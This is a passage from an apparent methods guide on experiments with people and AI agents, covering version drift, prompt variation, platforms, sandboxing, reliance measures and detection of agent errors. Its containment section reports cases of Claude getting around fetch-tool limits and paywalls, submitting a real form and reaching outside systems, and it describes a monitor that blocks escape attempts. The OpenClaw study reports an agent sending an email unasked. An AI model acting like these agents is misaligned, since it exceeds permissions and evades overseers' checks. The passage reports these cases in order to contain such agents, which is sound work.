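Other tools identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. These tools can reveal that a provider has swapped one model for another, but are poor at detecting small changes within the same model.

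Researchers may also not get the sampling settings they request. The main one is the temperature, T. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). Suppose the agent is choosing between "four" and "two" o'clock, and "four" scores one point higher. It will draw "four" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, and the gateway didn't report the temperature it applied. Even a temperature near zero doesn't guarantee identical replies, since the scores fluctuate, partly because providers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests.

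Logs should cover every model call, since one agent can contain several models. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Its AI tutors generated a lesson plan and then taught by chat. In 41 pilot sessions, one model wrote the plan and another taught, so a log of the chat model alone would have been misleading.

### Which changes bias the comparison

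An update that reaches every condition at once leaves the comparison fair only if the conditions are balanced over time. Suppose some participants approve every step an agent takes to buy tickets, and others approve only its plan. Halfway through the study, an update makes the agent three minutes slower in both conditions. If the researchers split each day's sessions evenly between the conditions, the update adds 1.5 minutes to both average times and the difference between them stays the same.

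Suppose that 70% of the plan-approval sessions ran before the update, but 30% of the step-approval sessions did. The update then adds 0.9 minutes to the plan-approval average and 2.1 minutes to the step-approval average. Plan approval therefore looks 1.2 minutes better than it is, even though every session on a given day used the same agent.

An update can also change the effect being measured. If plan approval saves six minutes before the update and two minutes after it, a study with half its sessions on each version will report an average of four minutes, which is wrong for both. Researchers who know when the update happened can report the two periods separately. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers prevent the problem by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study.

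Conditions that use different models are more exposed to updates, because a provider may update one model and not the other. The models may also differ in speed from the start. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2026), in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, timed replies from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When text appeared as it arrived, the median wait for the first characters was between 0.55 and 2.04 seconds, but in the slowest combination one reply in 20 took more than 20 seconds. Waiting times depended mainly on the model and its provider. Participants may therefore prefer one agent only because it answers sooner.

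Simple Chat hides some of this difference by revealing text at 20 milliseconds per character. But a 300-character reply takes six seconds to appear and a 900-character reply takes 18, so an experiment on reply length would also vary the wait. Showing each reply all at once after a fixed delay would avoid this, if the delay is long enough for nearly all replies to be ready.

### Checking that the agent behaved as assigned

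A manipulation check tests whether the treatment took the form the researcher intended. With an agent, researchers have to run this check before and after the sessions.

Before the study, the researcher should run each version of the agent many times on the real task, wording the requests in the different ways participants might. If the agent asks before paying in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. In a study with 200 sessions per condition, a 3% failure rate would mean about six participants in each condition whose agent pays without asking.

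Rerunning the same test requests later can reveal drift. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the decision to a person. For an agent, this share will rarely be zero, even without an update. If the agent asks before paying in 90% of runs, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The researcher therefore needs to know how much two batches from the same day differ before attributing a difference to an update. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure also misses changes within one kind of outcome. It would not detect a change in an agent that still buys tickets but now picks the wrong day.

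After the study, raters who don't know the conditions should score the transcripts for the assigned behaviour. They need to score every condition, because an agent may show the behaviour without being told to. Suppose an agent told to explain its choices does so in 85% of sessions, and the comparison agent does so in 40%. The conditions then differ by 45 percentage points instead of the 100 that the design assumed. If the study finds no effect of explanations, this smaller difference may be the reason.

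Sessions in which the agent misbehaved should stay in the main analysis, for the same reason that control participants who cheat should. The participant may have caused the misbehaviour. For example, the agent is likely to give no explanation to somebody who types "just buy them".

### Why one prompt is one stimulus

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people spend less time checking a friendly agent's work. The researcher writes one friendly prompt and one neutral prompt, and recruits 400 people. Strictly, the result applies only to those two prompts. The friendly prompt may also make the agent write longer replies or ask fewer questions, and recruiting more people will not show which of these differences affected the time spent checking.

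A formula makes the problem clearer. Let σₚ be the standard deviation between prompts written for the same purpose, and σ the standard deviation between participants. With k prompts and n participants in each condition, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

2σₚ² / k + 2σ² / n

Adding participants shrinks only the second term. If σₚ is 2 minutes and σ is 8 minutes, one prompt and 200 participants per condition give a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 2.9 minutes. With 2,000 participants per condition, it falls only to 2.8 minutes. Spreading the original 200 over ten prompts reduces it to 1.2 minutes.

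Prompt wording can make a large difference. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave an AI three problems from an international programming contest in nine prompt styles, with nine runs for each. Average scores ranged from about 37 to 48 out of 100, and no style was best on all three problems. Because wording can affect results, *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) tested its models with 30 variations of each prompt.

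The best prompt may also depend on the model. In a *StudentBench* pilot with 312 participants, people learned more from three AI tutors when the prompts were short. With two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the longer prompts did better, by 3.5 and 4.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the later comparison was between additional groups of learners and those from the main study. Tests for differences between tutors within the pilot and within the later pair were also inconclusive. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that a prompt they chose for one model will suit the next.

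To support a general claim about friendly agents, a study needs to test several friendly prompts, ideally on models from more than one company. Each participant can be randomly assigned one combination of prompt and model, so the study need not be much larger than one with a single prompt. A ticket seller testing an agent before launch has a narrower question and can use just the prompt its customers will get.

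### From a fixed transcript to an open agent

How much researchers can hold constant also depends on how they present the agent. A fixed transcript gives them the most control. Every participant reads the same record of an agent buying tickets, for example, and then answers questions about it. However, participants cannot interrupt the agent or tell it what they want.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden researcher (the "wizard") plays the AI, operating the browser and writing replies to the participant's typed requests. Participants can ask for anything, and the wizard can make a particular mistake at a chosen moment. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among the typical approaches in research on people and robots. But a wizard's behavior can also change between participants. Wizards get faster with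 practice, grow tired, and may treat participants differently because they know which condition they are acting out. They also write much more slowly than a model, which can reveal that a person is replying. A script and a log of every departure from it reduce these problems.

A constrained live agent uses a real model, but the researchers control the part under study. In the ticket task, ordinary code could choose the four o'clock entry while the model explains the choice and answers questions. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment of this kind, in which the agent will give short, medium or long answers, in either technical or everyday language, while the task stays the same. The model may not follow such instructions every time, so researchers need to score the transcripts.

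An open live agent makes its own choices, as a commercial product would. This is the most realistic option, but some participants may never see the behaviour the researcher is studying. If the agent books the wrong day in only one session in ten, a study of how people react to that mistake needs ten times as many sessions as one that builds the mistake in. Open agents are better for measuring a product's overall effect. For questions about one feature, a constrained agent seems the best default, because participants can still direct it and the researcher can decide what varies.

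### Platforms for running the sessions

Several research groups have built software that handles the chat windows, random assignment and logs. The most widely documented is Google DeepMind's Deliberate Lab. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88 experimenters used the platform in 12 months to create 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. *Pairit* (2026) describes the platform that grew out of Ju and Aral's advertising experiment. The platform in *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is built around Shape Factory, a trading game originally used to study teams of people working in different places.

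| Platform | What the researcher controls | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate Lab | The stages of a group session, and each agent's prompt and model | Chats, survey answers, model calls and the study's configuration |
| Pairit | Pages, pairing, randomisation, prompts and editing rights, all in one file | Model identifier, sampling settings, system prompt and raw output, plus every edit to shared documents |
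| HARP | Prompt, reply length, tone, model settings and the timing of surveys | Conversations, reply speed, and pauses and deletions while people type |
| Simple Chat | Prompt, model, and limits on turns and tokens, inside an existing online survey | Conversations, token use and cost |
| Shape Factory platform | Who sees what, who can chat, and how fast the agent responds | People's actions and the agent's prompts and tool calls on one timeline |

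Pairit logs more of what can change in the model than the other platforms are described as logging. Ju and Aral acknowledge that a log can't restore a model the provider has withdrawn, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat the study exactly. The Shape Factory platform is better suited to comparing agents with people. It gives agents only the information and actions that human participants have, and checks each action against the game's rules before carrying it out.

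The platforms differ in how much they have been used. Deliberate Lab and Pairit have each handled thousands of participants. Yao and colleagues report case studies with 16 participants each, and Zhu and colleagues had not begun collecting data when they presented HARP in July 2026. The teams' comparisons of rival platforms also call for some caution. Yao and colleagues class Pairit with software built for one fixed task, whereas Ju and Aral, who co-founded the company that maintains it, emphasise how many designs it allows. The two papers may describe different versions of Pairit. All five platforms centre on chat, shared documents or games, so anyone running the ticket experiment would have to add a browser and a website.

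On Deliberate Lab, the stages of an experiment lock once the first participant joins, but experimenters can still edit an agent's prompt or switch its model during a live session. *Epitome* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also presents on-the-fly adjustments as a feature of its platform. Such changes are useful in testing, because a researcher who sees the agent misunderstand a request can reword the prompt and try again within a minute. In a trial, they mean that later participants interact with a different agent than earlier participants did. Changing the agent only in the condition that looks broken also biases the comparison between conditions.

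It is safer to freeze the prompts before the first real session and save a copy with the analysis plan. If a fault is serious enough to fix, the researcher can pause every condition, fix it, and restart under a new version number. Sessions from before the change stay in the data as a separate period.

### Containing the agent

An agent with a browser can also affect people outside the study. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetched web pages. Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but it cut off live web access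 for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

The best protection for the ticket study is a sandbox, an environment that contains a copy of the museum's website and has no connection to the real one. The researcher can reset the copy before each session so that every participant finds the same prices and number of tickets. However, people may check less carefully when no real money is at stake. Paying them a bonus for correct tickets would restore some of the incentive.

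Researchers need to test the sandbox's isolation themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online. A ticket agent is much less likely to break into other systems than a model taking a hacking test, but the same error could let it submit real bookings. Before the first session, a researcher should confirm that outside websites can't be reached from inside the sandbox by trying to open one.

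The agent should also have only the permissions the task requires. It can use an invented name and a test card, and it doesn't need access to the participant's email or saved passwords. If the study has to use the real museum website, a payment card with a 40-euro limit caps the cost of a mistake. The network, browser or card should enforce such limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt.

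Stop rules specify in advance what happens when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor for the company's own tests that other studies could copy. If the monitor detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the ticket study, the rule could end a session when the agent tries to leave the approved site or spend more than 40 euros, and pause the whole study if anything reaches a real website. The stopped sessions should stay in the analysis, since one version of the agent may trigger the rule more often than another.

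## Measuring what people and agents do together

Once every participant gets the same agent, the researcher has to decide what to record. There are four kinds of measure, and a study that relies on only one can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

| Kind of measure | In the ticket task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Result: quality, time and cost | Correct tickets, minutes taken, euros spent | Whether the buyer understood or checked anything |
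| Process: messages, edits, approvals and interruptions | Changes to the plan, refused payments, times the buyer took over the browser | Why the buyer acted, and whether they read what they approved |
| Self-report: trust, workload and ownership (the feeling that the work is one's own) | Ratings after the purchase | Mistakes the buyer never noticed, and the time the agent really saved |
| Later performance without the agent | Buying tickets by hand a week later | Skill at directing an agent |

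### Results and process

An average quality score can hide differences between whole sets of work. In the advertising experiment by Ju and Aral, people with an agent wrote better text, but their ads were more alike. Rating each ad separately would not reveal this similarity, which matters to an advertiser who wants to test ten different ideas.

Process measures can also conflict. People with an agent made far fewer edits than people with a human partner but sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task. They had largely switched from writing to giving instructions, so someone who counted only edits might wrongly conclude that they had lost interest.

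Listing the ways people can supervise an agent helps researchers choose which events to log. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) cites four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the work and review afterwards. For the ticket buyer, these could mean setting a spending limit, editing the plan, watching the browser and checking the confirmation. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) splits each session into periods when the agent is running and periods when it is not, then labels the user's actions in each. The split is useful because opening the museum's website may be monitoring while the agent is running and review when it is not.

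Logs are a poor record of how much time people spend watching an agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), interventions took about 14 to 24 seconds on average, but users had to keep watching in case they needed to step in, so intervention time understates how much attention the agent required. The time people take to approve a plan is also hard to interpret. A buyer who approves a long plan after two seconds can't have read it, but one who takes two minutes may have been doing something else.

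### Weight of advice

Reliance is the extent to which people's decisions follow an AI's advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. A buyer who distrusts the agent may still accept its choice because they have no time to check it.

When the advice is a number, the standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

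Suppose a participant expects to queue for 40 minutes at the museum. The agent's estimate is 60 minutes, and the participant then revises theirs to 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so the participant moved three quarters of the way towards the agent's estimate. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full.

A weight of 0.75 is high compared with past studies. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. But a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, treats moving halfway as generally rational if the advice is well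 intentioned and independent of the first estimate. If the agent is much better than the participant at predicting queues, even 0.75 may be too low.

The ratio is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. A participant who starts at 58, hears 60 and ends at 55 has a weight of −1.5, although all three numbers are similar. If the participant starts at 60, the formula divides by zero. Researchers should decide how to treat these cases before they see the data.

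Averages can mislead too. If half the participants ignore the agent and half copy its answer, the mean is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway toward that answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes this problem in earlier research on advice. Plotting the individual values distinguishes the two cases.

### Appropriate reliance

When people choose between options, researchers can count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they change their answer after seeing its advice. Neither count shows whether following the advice was a good idea. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers therefore count how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

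In this invented example, a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the agent's advice on each and then answers again.

| First answer | Agent's advice | Questions | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

The participant accepted correct advice 75 times and rejected wrong advice six times, so 81 of the 100 decisions look appropriate. But in 55 of those 81, the participant already had the right answer and the agent agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases.

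A stricter approach uses only the 40 disagreements. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the participant corrected after good advice, here 20 out of 25, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the participant kept despite bad advice, here 6 out of 15, or 40%. This participant took most of the good advice but also followed most of the bad advice. The 81% doesn't show this, and it is one point above the 80% the agent would have scored alone.

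In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that judging each decision by whether the AI was right mixes up two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, and they may follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose the information on the screen was enough to settle every question. The ideal decision-maker would follow the agent in 25 of the 40 disagreements and get all 40 right. The participant followed it in 29 and got 26 right. Someone who also followed it 29 times, but in the best cases, would get 36 right. Following the agent too often therefore accounts for four of the participant's 14 errors, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other ten. Telling the participant how accurate the agent is might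 help with the first problem, while the second requires clearer information or more reason to study it.

### When there is no right answer or first opinion

Weight of advice and the stricter measures of appropriate reliance both require recording the participant's opinion before they see the advice. To judge whether participants relied on the advice too much, researchers also need a correct answer, or at least a way to compare the agent's accuracy with the participants'. When people work with agents, researchers often have neither an initial opinion nor a way to judge accuracy.

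In the farming trial, for example, either option was defensible and the agent usually gave its opinion first. A ticket agent may give no advice. The buyer sees a finished purchase that contains a dozen small decisions. If the buyer keeps the tickets, researchers still learn little about which of those decisions the buyer would have made.

Most research on reliance has not covered these situations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Most reliance studies use classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and there are few measures of reliance on generative AI.

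A researcher can ask participants to write down their own choice first, but this changes the task because people may defend an opinion once they commit to it. Asking only a random half of participants would show how much asking affects the results. Randomising the agent's preference, as in the farming trial, avoids both requirements but can't show whether the agent's influence helped. To test that, independent raters can score the finished work, or researchers can place a known mistake in the agent's work and see who catches it.

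### Expected and measured time savings

People's accounts of their own work are easy to collect but can be badly wrong. The developers in METR's first study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and few of the analysts in the farming trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested people's expectations in three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks all took under five minutes and included adding numbers, naming Olympic medallists and writing a product review. In the second study, 600 people forecast how long the tasks would take alone and with help. Some were asked about help from AI, and the rest about help from another participant. A sample of 1,001 people was randomly assigned to do the tasks either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot.

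| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long the tasks would take without AI, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. The measured time saving was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI added ten seconds, partly because people had to write a prompt. Everyone in the AI condition had to send at least one prompt, even to add 27 and 56, so the figures show the effect of requiring people to use AI.

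These were forecasts, and although 307 people were in both samples, Yu and colleagues compared only the averages of the two. The comparison therefore shows that expectations are unreliable, but it doesn't test whether people misjudge time they have just spent. The third study comes closer to testing that. Participants were assigned to do two tasks with or without AI, then chose whether to use it on two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Experience of AI also made their judgement worse, as they were less likely to recognise that working alone was faster.

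The error may be smaller on longer tasks, where writing a prompt takes up less of the total time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people, also found that participants expected AI to save time when it did not.

Self-report is still the obvious way to measure how hard a task feels. Yu and colleagues used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Participants in the second study rated their effort 2.36 out of 7 when working alone and 1.74 with AI. AI made the tasks feel easier without making them much quicker, so effort ratings are not a substitute for timing the task.

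Effort ratings are also hard to compare fairly when participants choose whether to use AI. In the first study, which gave them that choice, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99). People may have turned to AI when they found a task hard, which could make AI appear to increase effort even if it reduced it.

### Separating errors from overstepping

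A single satisfaction rating can't show whether users dislike an agent's work or dislike how much it did without asking. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) measured the two separately. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, including the three below.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
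|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this in their written comments, although most considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is users' regret about an action they had not authorised, even if the agent did it well. A developer who saw only the success ratings might have tried to improve the agent's writing, but most students wanted a preview.

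The separation isn't complete, because the email task also had the lowest success rating and some of the discontent may have been about quality. It is also debatable whether the agent overstepped its permission, since the task was to write and send an email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still expected a final check. In a clearer example, from the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

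All the students did the tasks in the same order, with a version of the agent that sends emails without a preview. A ticket experiment could separate the two complaints by randomising whether the agent buys the right tickets and whether it asks before paying. Among buyers with the right tickets, any difference in satisfaction between those who were asked and those who weren't would come from asking. The researcher should also record what each buyer had permitted, because an agent oversteps only when it exceeds a limit someone has set.

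### What people can do without the agent

People can produce better work with AI but, once it is removed, do worse than people who never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, which took about 13 minutes, people worked through 12 fraction problems alone or with a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

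The exclusion rules probably exaggerated this gap. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members.

In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a panel of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups lost something from the screen. Exclusions were now about 12% in each group. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, 71% against 77%, but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipped problems, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

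In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the final problems and the control group 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems. Across the three trials, the evidence that people performed worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. Because the test came immediately, the worse performance could reflect either a lasting loss of skill or a brief reaction to losing help.

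*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) studied longer and harder work. Of the 573 Boston Consulting Group consultants who began the trial, 487 completed both of their 90-minute data science tasks. One group had ChatGPT and training in how to use it. The other had training in how to use Google and websites such as the programming forum Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction.

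Afterwards, everybody answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did neither better nor worse than the control group. The trial therefore does not support the harm that Liu and colleagues found, though five questions are too few to settle the matter. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a later version of the paper, reports only "no evidence" of lasting knowledge. The trial did find a different kind of harm. On each of four problems that ChatGPT could not solve, people who had used it rated its chances of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

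Other experiments have found effects in opposite directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two of them. In Barcaui's experiment, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In one by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, but they chose to use the assistant that way and may have been better learners from the start.

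Liu's and Wiles's participants used chatbots, which leave at least some of the steps to the person. An agent can do the whole task, so its users may get less practice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared chatbots and agents in programming and found that agents raised scores on the task but harmed understanding of the code. Among chatbot users, better programmers scored higher, but nearly all agent users scored well. When participants then extended their code without AI, previous skill predicted success in the chatbot group but not in the agent group.

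Agents could also teach people, for example if a buyer learns to use the museum's website by watching an agent use it. A person who will always have an agent may seldom need to work entirely alone. They are more likely to have to take over when the agent gets stuck, or change a booking it made. A ticket study could test people on both tasks a week later, along with an ordinary purchase by hand, and compare their results with those from a test before the study.

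### Coding transcripts with a language model

Many process measures require labeling each message, for example as an instruction, a correction or an objection. Researchers call this coding. Ju and Aral's participants sent 182,607 messages, which is too many for a small team to read. A language model can label them, as long as people check a sample.

1. The researchers write a codebook that defines each label and gives borderline examples. For the delegation study, two researchers separately coded the comments of the first five students, then compared their codes and resolved the differences.
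2. Two people independently label a random sample of messages from every condition, without knowing the condition if possible.
3. The model gets the same codebook. The researchers adjust its prompt on one part of the sample and test it on the rest.
4. They compare the model's labels with the human ones, separately for each label and each condition.
5. They freeze the model and the prompt, label everything, and use the human sample to correct the results.

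Simple agreement can be deceptive. If only 5% of messages are objections, a model that never finds one will agree with a perfect coder 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless model has a kappa of zero because its agreement is no higher than chance would produce. The two coders in the delegation study agreed 91% of the time and had a kappa of 0.84, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 44% agreement.

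Even a model that labels messages accurately overall can create a false result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that 95% accuracy isn't enough if the errors are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose 20% of participants' messages are objections, whether or not the agent explains its choices. Explanations make the objections subtler, so the model finds only 60% of them when the agent explains its choices, compared with 90% when it doesn't. The model will report objection rates of 12% and 18%, and explanations will seem to reduce objections by a third, even though it labelled 95% of all messages correctly.

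Researchers can use the human sample to correct this. If people find objections in 20% of the sampled messages with explanations and the model finds them in 12% of the same messages, researchers add eight percentage points to the model's overall rate for that condition. The sample has to be random, and a small one makes the corrected figure imprecise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages that make such corrections in more complicated analyses.

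Human labels aren't always right either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where different language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Running several models is therefore a cheap way to find messages where the codebook is unclear. Those messages should stay in the data, because one condition may contain more of them than another.

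The choice of grading model can also favour one condition. Wiles and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to grade answers that were not simply right or wrong, in a trial where only the treatment group had access to GPT-4. A data scientist checked the grading, but a model may give higher grades to writing that resembles its own. People could check for this bias by grading a sample from both groups without knowing which group each answer came from.

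## Testing whether people notice an agent's mistakes

To learn whether people notice an agent's mistakes, researchers can show them work that contains known mistakes and count how many they catch. Approval logs only show that somebody pressed a button, and most measures of reliance need a first opinion, which an agent's user may never have formed. Companies already depend on people to catch mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed the mistake, and it reached more than 170 apps.

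### How to run the test

For the ticket task, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose requests with answers that the researcher can check. "Saturday afternoon" is too vague, but "Saturday, with at least two hours inside" makes a four o'clock entry plainly wrong if the museum closes at five.
2. Obtain faulty runs, either by collecting the agent's own failures or by seeding errors, which means placing mistakes in its work.
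3. Mix the faulty runs with correct ones at a stated rate and in random order. Some participants should see the correct version of a request and others the faulty version, so that the faulty runs don't also happen to be the hardest to judge.
4. Show each result together with the trace, the record of the agent's steps that a user would see.
5. Ask whether the result is correct, how confident the participant is, and what is wrong with it, if anything. Record the time taken to reach the verdict.

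Asking participants what is wrong lets researchers identify those who reject a faulty run for a reason unrelated to the mistake, such as disliking the price when the agent got the date wrong.

Seeding errors lets researchers choose their size and position, but seeded errors may not resemble the mistakes agents really make. The rest of the trace also has to fit the seeded error, or people will notice the mismatch rather than the error itself. Errors from real runs avoid both problems, but researchers can't control how hard they are to spot.

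*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) seeded errors in Python code. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the code passed the check but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

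Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. They made some further check in 65 of the 71 cases, but the checks produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and participants understood that evidence in 30. Counting checks would therefore have greatly overestimated how well people supervised the agent. Confidence was also a poor guide, because participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

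The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, a difference that had not shown up in the pilot. Each seeded error is a single stimulus, like a single prompt, so a study with only two or three mostly measures how hard those particular errors are to find.

### What makes people more vigilant

People check more carefully when they expect mistakes. Participants in the Python study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

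Research on visual search offers much more evidence that rarity matters. Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). This happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes little. Targets typically appear in half of laboratory searches, but in well below 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks. Experiments on agents also use high error rates. In the Python study, the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of six tasks.

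Knowing about the test can also change how people behave. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions", while another checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group. Showing results to a random half of participants would separate the effect of practice from the effect of seeing the results.

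Researchers often ask participants to think aloud, which can reveal why they accept a bad result. But people who have to explain themselves may check more carefully than they otherwise would, and talking takes time. A study that measures speed or how often people catch mistakes should either leave out the instruction or give it to a random half of participants.

Researchers can also randomise the error rate. Everyone could judge 20 runs, with ten faulty runs in one group's set and two in the other's. Those two would also be among the first group's ten. Comparing how often each group catches the two shared faulty runs would show how much the rarity of errors affects whether people notice them.

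### Skill and suspicion

A higher catch rate doesn't always mean that people have become better at finding errors, because someone who rejects every run will catch every error. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well people tell faulty work from correct work and how inclined they are to reject work in general. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

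The theory assumes that each run gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and that the reviewer rejects the run if the evidence passes a threshold. Faulty runs give more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. Let H be the share of faulty runs that people reject (hits) and F the share of correct runs that they reject (false alarms). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

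d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

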